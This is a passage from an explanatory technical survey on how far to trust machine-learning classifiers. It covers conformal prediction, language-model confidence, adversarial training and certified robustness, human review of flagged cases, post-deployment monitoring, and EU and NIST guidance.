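The guarantee comes from counting. Put the new image's score for its correct class in line with the 99 calibration scores. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places (leaving ties aside). It takes one of the first 95 places with a probability of 95 per cent, and in exactly those cases the set contains the correct label. In general, with *n* calibration images and an allowed failure rate α, the threshold is the score at place (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded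 up, and

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

where C(X) is the set for input X.

The argument holds even if the probabilities are inaccurate, but only if the 100 images are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. Images drawn independently from one source are exchangeable. Exchangeability may fail for photographs from a new camera or a different hospital, and it fails for images that an attacker has altered.

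Like calibration, the guarantee applies to an average over images. The sets could contain the right label for 99 per cent of familiar images and 59 per cent of unfamiliar ones, and still reach 95 per cent overall when a tenth of the images are unfamiliar. If that share later rises to half, coverage falls to 79 per cent, even though neither kind of image has become harder. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets. With a calibration set of only 99 images, long-run coverage typically differs from 95 per cent by about 2 points.

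A network with poor probabilities meets the guarantee by producing larger sets. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* reports set sizes for a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, using a score that adds up the probabilities from the most likely label down to the correct one. The sets averaged 3.2 labels at 90 per cent coverage, 6.9 at 95 per cent and 25.8 at 99 per cent.

The size of a prediction set can be a misleading measure of doubt. In the same work, the network gave its top label a probability of 1.0 for one image, which it classified correctly, and 0.998 for another, for which it ranked the correct label only 27th. Sets based on these probabilities would be small for both images. The negative energies, calculated from the logits, differed more, at 32.5 and 14.1, so the method multiplies each score by a factor that grows with the negative energy. This shrinks the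 sets for familiar-looking images and enlarges them for unfamiliar ones. At 99 per cent coverage, the average set size fell from 25.8 to 22.9 labels.

The method produced a much larger set for a brain scan shown to an ImageNet classifier, which is a useful warning. But ImageNet has no label for brain scans, so no set of its labels could contain the right one.

### What a language model's confidence measures

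A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using softmax to give every possible next token a probability. When a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, the probability of that letter works like a classifier's confidence. In free text, a token's probability also depends on how the answer is worded. For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia might give a 60 per cent probability to starting its answer with "Canberra" and 35 per cent to starting with "The", as in "The capital is Canberra". The model's overall probability of naming Canberra is then higher than 60 per cent.

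When a model writes "I am 95 per cent sure", it generates the number as it does the rest of the text. The number is not read from the softmax output and may differ from the probability the model assigns to its answer. Training can bring stated confidence closer to how often the model is right, but confirming this requires comparing its answers with the correct ones.

Another method is to ask the model the same question many times. If 19 of 20 replies name Canberra, the agreement is 95 per cent. This measures consistency, but a model that has learned a false fact can repeat it every time.

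All three numbers can be tested in the same way as a classifier's confidence, by grouping answers and counting how many are right, but the results for one do not apply to the others. Methods for correcting confidence are less well studied for language models than for image classifiers. Berta and colleagues left language models out of their comparison and note that only a few of the methods can handle the large number of possible next tokens. Dogah's language models chose between three fixed labels, so his results do not show how far to trust a percentage that a chatbot writes.

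## Can a safe distance around an input be trained or proved?

Correcting a network's confidence does not move its decision boundary. Temperature scaling changes none of the network's answers, so a CIFAR-10 image that was 0.1 from the boundary stays 0.1 from it. To increase that distance, researchers mainly either train the network on the worst small change to each image or replace its single answer with a vote whose stability they can prove.

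### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights *w* that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the average loss small after an attacker has changed each image as harmfully as a size limit ε allows:

min over *w* of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(*w*; *x* + δ, *y*) ].

Here *y* is the correct label of image *x*, and δ is the change to the image. Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so the training program approximates it, usually with several steps of projected gradient descent. The program then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, which keep their original labels.

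The earlier example of a fragile feature shows how adversarial training can lower accuracy on unaltered inputs. The best classifier there uses a robust coordinate A and a fragile coordinate B to separate cats from dogs, and is right 99 per cent of the time. An attacker who may change each coordinate by 0.02 can cancel the whole average difference between cats and dogs on B, which cuts this classifier's accuracy to 67 per cent. Adversarial training with the same limit would push the weight on B to zero. The resulting classifier is only 84 per cent accurate on unaltered inputs, but the attack barely lowers that figure.

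The search for harmful changes also takes a lot of computation, because each step requires roughly as much as an ordinary weight update. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial*, put the total at about nine times that of ordinary training.

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, provides public leaderboards of robust networks. It tests each network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and counts an image as robust only if the network classifies it correctly and every attack fails. The table below gives CIFAR-10 results as of April 2026 and ImageNet results from a list last updated in about March 2025. The limits on how much an attack can change an image are measured in the L-infinity norm.

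| Collection and limit | Network and training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10, ordinary | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10, best adversarial | 92.16% | 67.73% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, best overall | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.52% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50, best adversarial | 64.02% | 34.96% |
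| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L, best overall | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Even with the best CIFAR-10 network, an attacker can overturn about one in five correct answers. On ImageNet the figure is about one in four, although the permitted change is half as large. With the network design held fixed, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.5 on ImageNet. Extra training images seem to reduce this loss. A well-known CIFAR-10 network from 2018, trained without any, had 87.14 per cent ordinary accuracy and 44.04 per cent robust accuracy. The current leader used 300 million synthetic images according to RobustBench, or 500 million according to Stalder and colleagues.

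The protection from adversarial training doesn't automatically extend to other kinds of change. In a small demonstration, Croce and colleagues added heavy artificial fog to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. An ordinary network classified 74.4 per cent of them correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified only 22.0 to 38.8 per cent correctly. Across many kinds of image damage, however, adversarial training helps on average.

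### A score that better attacks can lower

True robust accuracy counts only the images that no permitted change can make the network misclassify. At a limit of 8/255, each number in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 brightness levels, so there can be around 10^3780 altered versions of one image to check. As Salvatore and colleagues explain, a failed attack does not rule out a successful one, so robust accuracy measured with attacks is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

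Stronger attacks have lowered several scores on RobustBench. One entry built on the leading CIFAR-10 network scored 75.28 per cent against AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to its design reduced this to 73.10 per cent. Another fell from 71.28 to 64.20 per cent when researchers tested it with input changes calculated on its base network. A third fell from 18.50 to 7.40 per cent.

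A defence can make attacks fail without moving the boundary. Most attacks follow the gradient, so a defence that makes the gradient uninformative keeps them from finding the boundary. This is called gradient masking. Random noise can have a similar effect, because the attacker sees a different gradient on every run. Stalder and colleagues add noise to each image and then smooth it with a filter that preserves edges. On a small network, noise alone gave a robust accuracy of 25.5 per cent against a standard attack, but 12.0 per cent against one that averages over the noise. With the filter added, the figures were 36.5 and 18.9 per cent.

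They also combined this treatment with adversarial training in a much larger network and report a score of 74.32 per cent, slightly above the leading network's 73.71. But their score fell to 73.00 against the attack that averages over noise, so they have not beaten the record. Their clearer gain is in efficiency, with about 35 per cent of the leading network's training computation. They suspect that the filter masks gradients to some extent, although accuracy also improved against an attack they designed to avoid this problem. Croce and colleagues normally exclude randomised defences that come without a proof.

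### How much more computation would help?

Stalder and colleagues plotted robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against training computation. The line they fitted to earlier networks rises by about 4.2 points for each tenfold increase in computation. If that trend continued, going from 73.7 to 90 per cent would take roughly 7,000 times as much computation.

Ninety per cent may also be close to the highest achievable at this limit. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) summarises an earlier scaling study that projected a plateau near 90 per cent, partly because some permitted changes produce images that fool people too. No network has come close to that level.

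The computing requirements of adversarial training look more favourable in one study of text. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (October 2026) examines language models of different sizes that classify messages as spam or not. It measures how much computation adversarial training takes, including the search for attacks, to hold the attacks' success rate to at most 10 per cent while keeping accuracy on unaltered messages within 2 points of its starting value. This computation grew as model size to the power 0.60 (95 per cent interval 0.42 to 0.78), so doubling the size raised it by about half. As a share of pretraining computation, it fell from about 0.3 per cent for the smallest model to 0.03 per cent for the largest.

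This result depends on the attack used in training. None of the models reached the target when they trained against a weaker attack that uses random tokens. Size alone is not a dependable defence either, since *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* cites work in which larger language models were not consistently more robust.

### A vote among noisy copies

Adversarial training gives no guarantee against an attack that nobody has tried. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, offer one that works for a network of any design. Their method makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. Suppose that the network would give the top class to a share *p* of all possible noisy copies, and that *p* is more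 than half. Then no change to the image with an L2 norm below

*R* = σ·Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result of the vote. Φ(*z*) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve is below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33.

The proof looks for the worst network that could have produced the same vote. Changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Many different sets of inputs could hold a share *p* of the original cloud, and the one that loses most when the cloud moves is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. This boundary is σ·Φ⁻¹(*p*) from the image. After a move of length *r* towards it, the share still on the original side is

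Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ),

which stays above one half as long as *r* is less than *R*. Any other network with the same vote loses no more than this.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. With σ = 0.5, the noise has a typical length of 0.5 × √150,528, or about 194. If 99 per cent of noisy copies get the same label, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. The noise is about 167 times as long as the largest change the certificate covers.

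This ratio arises because the noise is random, while an attacker can choose a direction. The noise's length is spread over 150,528 perpendicular directions, so its typical size along any one of them is 0.5. An attacker can put a change of 1.16 entirely into a single direction, where it is more than twice the typical size of the noise.

A network can still recognise objects under this much noise because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar. Averaging each block of 7 by 7 pixels shrinks the picture to 32 by 32 and reduces the noise in each pixel value from 0.5 to about 0.07.

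The certificate applies to the vote, not to the underlying network's answer on a single image. That network may still have a boundary 0.1 away, because a thin pocket of wrong answers close to the image can contain too few of the noisy copies to change the vote. Stable answers under random noise can therefore guarantee the vote's margin, but they are weak evidence of the network's own margin.

Nobody can test every noisy copy, so a program estimates a lower limit for *p* from a sample. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, *p* is at least 0.993 with 99.9 per cent confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23 for σ = 0.5. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius is 1.91. Each certificate therefore takes many runs of the network and has a small chance of being wrong.

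### Why the certificate shrinks for L-infinity changes

Changing each of the *d* numbers in an image by ε gives a change with L2 norm ε√*d*. A certificate with L2 radius *R* therefore guarantees safety only for L-infinity changes up to *R*/√*d*. For the 224 by 224 image, a radius of 1.16 covers changes of up to 0.003 per number, about three-quarters of one brightness level.

The ImageNet limit of 4/255 is about five times larger and corresponds to an L2 radius of 6.1. Even if the network gave all 100,000 noisy copies the same label, certifying that radius would require noise with σ of about 1.6, more than the full range from black to white.

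The problem remains with other kinds of noise. In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved a limit for a broad class of distributions that add independent noise to each number. For noise of a given strength, the largest L-infinity radius these distributions can certify shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*d*. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) showed that, for any noise distribution, certifying a fixed L-infinity radius regardless of the underlying network requires the variance of the noise to grow in proportion to *d* for almost every pixel.

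Whether this much noise ruins the image depends on how similar neighbouring pixels are. Averaging blocks of 7 by 7 pixels reduces noise of 1.6 to about 0.23. Large shapes could survive the averaging, but the fine detail that separates two breeds of dog probably would not.

These limits apply to certificates that use only the results of the vote. Other methods analyse the weights of a particular network to prove that no permitted change to an input can flip the answer. RobustBench includes a small CIFAR-10 network verified this way. The proof covers 32.24 per cent of the test images, and the network still classifies 32.64 per cent correctly under the best known attacks, so its true robust accuracy lies between these figures. But it classifies only 44.73 per cent of unaltered images correctly. For the leading network, the table gives an upper bound of 73.71 per cent on robust accuracy and no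 proven lower bound.

### Does a robust network have to be large?

The leading networks on RobustBench are large, and Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that in some settings size is necessary. Suppose that a network with *m* adjustable numbers learns from *n* examples in *d* dimensions, and that the labels contain some random noise. If the network fits the training labels more closely than the noise level, then, leaving out constants and logarithms,

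*L* ≥ √(*nd*/*m*).

*L* is the largest factor by which the network can amplify a small change to its input. Keeping *L* near 1 takes about *n·d* adjustable numbers. For *n* = 50,000 images of *d* = 3,072 numbers each, that is about 1.5 × 10^8, whereas about 50,000 would normally be enough to fit the labels if smoothness did not matter. A network with 1.5 × 10^6 adjustable numbers, a hundredth of *n·d*, would have an *L* of at least about 10.

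The argument starts with one smooth function, fixed before the labels are randomly set to 1 or −1. In a space with concentration of measure, a function that changes slowly is almost constant over most of the space. It can't be near 1 on a sizable share of the inputs and near −1 on another sizable share, so its chance of matching all *n* labels is at most about exp(−*nd*/*L*²). With *N* functions, the chance that any of them matches is at most *N* times as large. A network with *m* adjustable numbers can represent roughly e^*m* distinguishable functions, so *m* must be at least about *nd*/*L*² for a match to be likely.

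The theorem requires inputs from a distribution with a strong form of concentration, or from a mixture of such distributions. It also requires label noise, weights that are not astronomically large, and an output that changes smoothly as the weights change. Photographs may not satisfy the first condition, because the distances between CIFAR-10 images vary widely. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law still holds for photographs if *d* is replaced by a smaller "effective" dimension. The figure of 1.5 × 10^8 is not a precise threshold, because the constants in the proof weaken the requirement by a factor of more than 6,500.

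Having enough adjustable numbers does not make a network robust. Bubeck and Sellke show that about *n·d* are sufficient by placing a small, smooth bump around each training point, with its height set by the label. That function fits the training data perfectly, but in the high-dimensional setting they consider, a new point almost always falls outside every bump, where the output is zero, so the function is no use for predicting labels for new inputs. The law concerns L2 changes, and it doesn't apply if training stops before the network starts fitting the noise.

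They give a "highly speculative" estimate that a robust ImageNet network would need 10^10 to 10^11 parameters, compared with 10^8 to 10^9 in the robust networks of the time. The estimate assumes the full ImageNet collection of 14 million images. Using the usual 1,000-class version, which has about 1.3 million, would make it ten times smaller.

### Models that describe images in words

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, are also sensitive to small changes. In *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models through the Lens of Intermediate Spectral*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma-3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5, which have 4 to 7 billion weights. They asked each model what an image showed, changed each number in the image by no more than a set limit (between 0.002 and 0.005), and compared the new description with the original.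 They used 100 ImageNet pictures for each combination of attack and limit.

At the lower end of this range, the descriptions mostly kept their meaning. Larger changes made them differ more from the originals, most for Qwen2.5-VL and least for Gemma-3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest change is only about one and a third brightness levels, a third of the limit in the ImageNet table.

The comparison measures how much a description changed, not whether the original description was correct. The attacks also had full access to the models' weights, so the results do not show how easily someone without that access could mislead a larger commercial system.

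Letting a model do more computation before it answers is another possible defence, but it seems to depend on some earlier adversarial training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports little benefit for a version of LLaVA-1.5 whose image encoder had received only light adversarial training, though the benefit was clearer when the changes to the images were smaller. Its explanation is that extra computation helps only if the altered image still resembles the model's training data, and that light adversarial training can make this true of more altered images.

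### A stable answer can be wrong

A certificate proves that an answer will stay the same for every change to the input up to a stated size, measured in a stated norm, but not that the answer is right. A classifier that labels every picture "cat" never changes its answer, so its certified radius is infinite, but it is right only 10 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10.

If a network classifies 99 per cent of the noisy copies of a dog photograph as "cat", the wrong answer gets the same radius of 1.16 as a right one would. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of labelled test images for which the answer is correct and certified to a given radius. A new image has no label to check the answer against, and if it shows something outside the network's list of classes, any answer certified for it is wrong.

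A certified radius can also be too large. Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits, and for some of them the network should have changed its answer, but the proof guaranteed that it would not.

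## How far should a practitioner rely on the system?

A test score, a calibrated confidence and a certified radius each justify trust only under particular conditions, so a practitioner needs to know where the inputs will come from before deciding how far to rely on an answer. The inputs may resemble the test set, they may have drifted from it, or an opponent may have chosen them to make the system fail.

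| Inputs | Evidence that counts | Evidence that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Like the test set | Error rate and calibration on new labelled cases from the same source | Results on a public benchmark, or on cases used to tune the system |
| Drifted | Error rate on recent labelled cases | The original test result, or a detector that raises no alarm |
| Chosen by an opponent | Failed attacks by testers who know the whole system, and proofs that cover the changes the opponent can make | High confidence, accuracy on ordinary inputs, or stability under random noise |

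One system can face all of these conditions. A camera that reads road signs sees ordinary signs on most days, snow-covered ones in winter and perhaps one that somebody has altered with stickers. The system cannot reliably tell these inputs apart, because near misses and attacks can both get past a detector. So the practitioner has to judge from the setting who can influence the inputs and what has changed since the last labelled test.

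### What a clean test can establish

Suppose a system makes no errors on *n* independent test cases. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a system makes no errors in *n* independent tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 3/*n*, where 3 approximates −ln 0.05. Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore requires about 3,000 tests without an error. With one error, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the same claim requires about 4,700 tests. Even a perfect score on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would show, at 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 3 in 10,000.

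The calculation requires independent cases. Two minutes of video contain 3,000 frames at 25 frames per second, but if they all show the same street, they count as far fewer than 3,000 independent tests. The cases must also be new to the team. If the team tries twenty networks on the same cases and keeps the one with no errors, that network may have passed by chance.

The bound holds only for the source that supplied the test cases, and only for that source's usual mix of cases. If night photographs make up 1 per cent of the source, 3,000 tests include about 30 of them. Even if the system makes no errors on those 30, its error rate on night photographs could be as high as about 10 per cent. A new camera or a new hospital is a new source and needs its own tests.

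A low error rate can still be too high for the job. At 1 error in 1,000, a system that handles a million inputs a day makes 1,000 errors a day. The October 2025 review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli) warns against treating accuracy as a measure of safety, since a 1 per cent failure rate can be enough to cause serious hazards.

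### Referring doubtful cases to a person

If the system makes too many errors, it can answer only high-confidence cases and refer the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and risk is its error rate on those cases. A risk-coverage curve shows how risk changes as the confidence threshold moves. The table gives four points on an invented curve for 10,000 cases.

| Confidence threshold | Cases accepted | Errors among them | Risk |
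|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |
| 0.80 | 9,000 | 180 | 2% |
| 0.95 | 8,000 | 80 | 1% |
| 0.99 | 6,000 | 30 | 0.5% |

At a threshold of 0.95, the system refers 2,000 cases, of which it would have got 420 (21 per cent) wrong. If the reviewers get 5 per cent of these wrong, they make 100 errors, and the total number of errors falls from 500 to 180. If they get 25 per cent wrong, they make 500 errors, and the total rises to 580. Referral therefore reduces errors only if the reviewers do better than the system on the referred cases, which tend to be the hard ones.

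Human reviewers do not always do better than the model. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini, a small language model from 2025, on questions about general knowledge, long documents and deception. The model was right on 68.9 per cent of the test questions, and a majority vote of the people on 49.9 per cent. Choosing between the two answers by confidence raised accuracy only to 69.3 per cent. People were right where the model was wrong on just 8.9 per cent of questions, so even referring exactly those questions to people would have raised accuracy only to about 78 per cent. On the questions where the model was least confident, people were right 28.4 per cent of the time and the model 37.7 per cent. Xu and colleagues recruited these people online, and specialists reviewing cases in their own field could do much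 better.

A risk-coverage curve measured on familiar cases can also underestimate the risk. Suppose that 100 of the 8,000 cases accepted at a threshold of 0.95 are unfamiliar, and that the system gets 40 of those wrong. The other 7,900 still produce 79 errors, so the total rises from 80 to 119 and the risk from 1 to about 1.5 per cent. The number of referrals stays the same, and no reviewer sees the extra errors.

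### Choosing and rechecking the threshold

A practitioner can set the threshold as follows:

1. Decide the highest acceptable risk and how many cases the reviewers can handle.
2. Run the system on labelled cases from the intended source that played no part in training or calibration, and count the errors among accepted cases at each possible threshold.
3. Calculate the 95 per cent upper bound on the risk at each threshold, and choose the lowest threshold whose bound is acceptable.
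4. Confirm the choice on a separate set of labelled cases, because the best of many thresholds may owe its result to chance.
5. After deployment, have people label a random sample of accepted cases at regular intervals.
6. Repeat the procedure whenever the network, its calibration or the source of inputs changes.

Suppose the highest acceptable risk is 1 per cent. In the invented example, the threshold of 0.95 gives 80 errors in 8,000 test cases, which is exactly 1 per cent, but the upper bound on the true error rate is about 1.2 per cent, so this threshold fails. The threshold of 0.99 passes, with an upper bound of about 0.7 per cent, but it doubles the number of referrals to 4,000. If the reviewers can handle only 2,000, the practitioner has to accept more risk, hire more reviewers or improve the classifier.

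Small samples are poor at detecting a moderate rise in risk. In a random sample of 300 accepted cases, a risk of 1 per cent produces 3 errors on average and a risk of 1.5 per cent produces 4.5, a difference that chance can easily hide. A practitioner would need a sample of about 3,000 to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing the rise, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. Checking the cases that a detector flags can reveal a cluster of errors sooner, even though most of the flags may be false. The random sample is still necessary because it can include errors that the detector misses.

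An experiment on detecting people in photographs shows how much protection a threshold can lose when the images change. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a second network to predict when an object detector, YOLOv8, would miss someone. They set its threshold on familiar photographs so that it would reject 5 per cent of the images in which YOLOv8 had found everyone. In familiar test photographs, YOLOv8 found 64.3 per cent of the people without this filter, and 84.5 per cent of the people in the images that passed it.

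Zimmermann and colleagues then used the same threshold on cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade figures, tattoos and photographs taken in bad weather. Across these six groups, the filter raised the average share of people found from 29.1 to only 34.2 per cent, so YOLOv8 still missed about two-thirds of the people in accepted images. For bad weather, the group most relevant to driving, the share rose from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent. In their conclusion, they claim about 85 per cent on both familiar and new kinds of image, which contradicts these results.

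### Monitoring after deployment

Correct labels often arrive late or not at all, so operators also look for signs of trouble that can be detected without labels. Hodge and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's inputs, outputs and response time, as well as the sensors and the flow of data. Changes can be sudden, such as a lighting failure in a warehouse where a robot works, or slow, such as plants growing around an agricultural robot. A monitor that compares each hour only with the previous one could miss slow changes.

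Each alarm needs a planned response. Hodge and colleagues suggest calling a human operator or switching to a safe mode with reduced performance, and retraining the system if the change lasts. The right response depends on the cause. For example, a blurred road sign may need different handling from a sign the system has never seen. Hodge and colleagues also point out that an unfamiliar input is not necessarily unsafe, because a system can handle some new situations correctly.

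A change in the right answers is harder to notice than a change in the inputs. If a bank changes its definition of a suspicious payment, the payments look the same as before, but some should now be classified differently. A monitor that checks only inputs and outputs won't detect this.

Several methods estimate accuracy from unlabelled inputs. One of them, average thresholded confidence, uses labelled validation images to set a confidence threshold so that the share of images above it equals the network's accuracy. If the network is right on 90 per cent of these images, 90 per cent of them will exceed the threshold. If only 80 per cent of new images exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 80 per cent. Another method compares the answers of different networks and treats more agreement as a sign of higher accuracy.

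In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such methods on 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. For each method and dataset, they ranked the models by the method's score and by true accuracy, then measured the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. They call a method effective on a dataset if the correlation is above 0.7. The table shows five of the datasets.

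| New images | Thresholded confidence | Agreement between networks | Effective methods, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, artificially damaged photographs | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2, newly collected photographs | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| iWildCam, wildlife cameras in new places | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17, tissue images from different hospitals | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays of women who were ill | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

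The methods work well on artificial damage, which earlier studies mostly used, but much less reliably on changes that occur in practice. Yu and colleagues suspect that overconfidence about particular groups explains some of the worst results. In a collection of celebrity photographs, for example, networks learned to associate blond hair with women, so they tended to confidently classify blond men as not blond.

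The CheXpert result probably exaggerates the problem. Every X-ray in that test shows an ill patient, so the best network is the one that labels the most images "ill". Some of the methods compare the mix of predicted labels with the mix in the validation data, which penalises that network. A hospital's usual X-rays would include healthy patients. But the tissue and wildlife images come from several classes, and most or all of the methods failed on those as well.

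Even a high correlation does not show an operator whether their model's accuracy has fallen. Yu and colleagues measured how well each method ranks many models on the same data, but an operator usually has only one model. A method could rank every model correctly while overestimating each one's accuracy by 20 points. A drop in estimated accuracy is a good reason to label some recent cases, but labelling is still worthwhile when the estimate is steady.

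### When an opponent chooses the input

High confidence is not evidence that a decision is correct when an attacker may have chosen the input. Attacked images usually received higher confidence than unmodified ones in Kalita and Singh's tests, so a rule that sends low-confidence images to a person for review would tend to send the unmodified ones and accept the attacked ones.

The 3/*n* rule doesn't apply either, because an opponent looks for errors instead of sampling inputs at random. Even an unskilled opponent can succeed by persistence. If a system is wrong on 1 in 1,000 ordinary inputs, someone who submits 3,000 of them has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error, and can then submit that input repeatedly.

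Testing for this condition starts with a threat model, which should cover what the opponent knows about the system, what they can change and how many attempts they get. Testers should then attack the whole system, including any filter, detector and threshold, and adapt their methods to each part. If they find no successful attack, the strength of that evidence depends on how thoroughly they searched. A certificate covers every change within its limit, but stickers on a road sign may be far outside it.

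If an attack would be profitable and nobody has tested for it, a practitioner should not rely on the classifier's answer alone to authorise an expensive or dangerous action. A second check is most useful if it relies on information the attacker cannot easily change. For example, a bank that reads cheques from photographs can compare the amount with the customer's own record of the payment.

### How people use a stated confidence

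Showing users a system's confidence helps only if they can learn what it means. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI's answers were right. In each of 50 rounds, participants watched coloured dots for a second, then saw which colour the AI had picked as most common and how confident it was. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the AI's confidence could help participants judge its answer. After each round, they learned whether they had judged correctly.

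The AI was right half the time, and each participant saw one of four kinds of confidence. The table shows how often they judged the AI's answers correctly.

| Stated confidence | First 10 rounds | Last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, higher when the AI was wrong | 42% | 69% |

People can therefore learn to correct for confidence that is consistently too high or too low. Reversed confidence was much harder to correct for, and 44 per cent of the participants who saw it failed to reach 60 per cent accuracy in the last 20 rounds. Attacks can create a similar reversal in practice. Even with standard confidence, participants accepted 18 per cent of the AI's wrong answers in the last ten rounds.

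People would probably learn more slowly at work, because a system that is right 95 per cent of the time makes only two or three errors in 50 cases, and its users may never hear about them. The experiment had no group that saw answers without the system's confidence, so it does not show whether displaying confidence is better than hiding it.

Other experiments give little reason to expect that displaying confidence alone will help much. Zhang and colleagues (2020), cited in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025), found that showing confidence helped people match their trust to the model's performance but was not enough to improve the decisions people and model made together. When Nizri and colleagues ran tests on rain forecasts and loans, calibrating the displayed probabilities did not by itself bring people's decisions closer to the predictions.

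Trusting a system more is not necessarily an improvement. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed an AI's outlines of diseased areas on spinal scans, with and without a display of its uncertainty. With the display, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5, and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. These measures do not show whether the physicians caught more of the AI's errors.

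Human review can fail badly when a system's advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. The researchers made up the suggestions and chose how many would be wrong, so the results do not measure errors with a real product.

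A reviewer who sees the system's answer first is therefore not an independent check. Asking for the reviewer's own judgement beforehand should help but may not be enough. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes another simulation, in which trainee radiologists categorised breast images and chose treatment plans. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, they switched to a wrong plan to match it in 19.4 per cent of the cases they had categorised correctly.

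### What official documents require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from its surroundings. Where appropriate, it must also have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including inputs designed to make a model fail. The article sets no numerical limits, so providers still have to justify their own error rates and threat models.

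These duties do not apply yet. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. A system on the market before the relevant date is generally covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* adds that the Act applies in full to medical devices but only in a limited way to motor vehicles, which fall mainly under separate vehicle legislation.

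The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning as voluntary guidance. The 2025 edition covers both classifiers and generative models. It classifies attacks by when they happen in the system's life and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Adversarial examples are "evasion" attacks, which target a trained system, whereas "poisoning" attacks corrupt its training. A practitioner can use these categories to write a threat model and to check which kinds of attack the tests left out.
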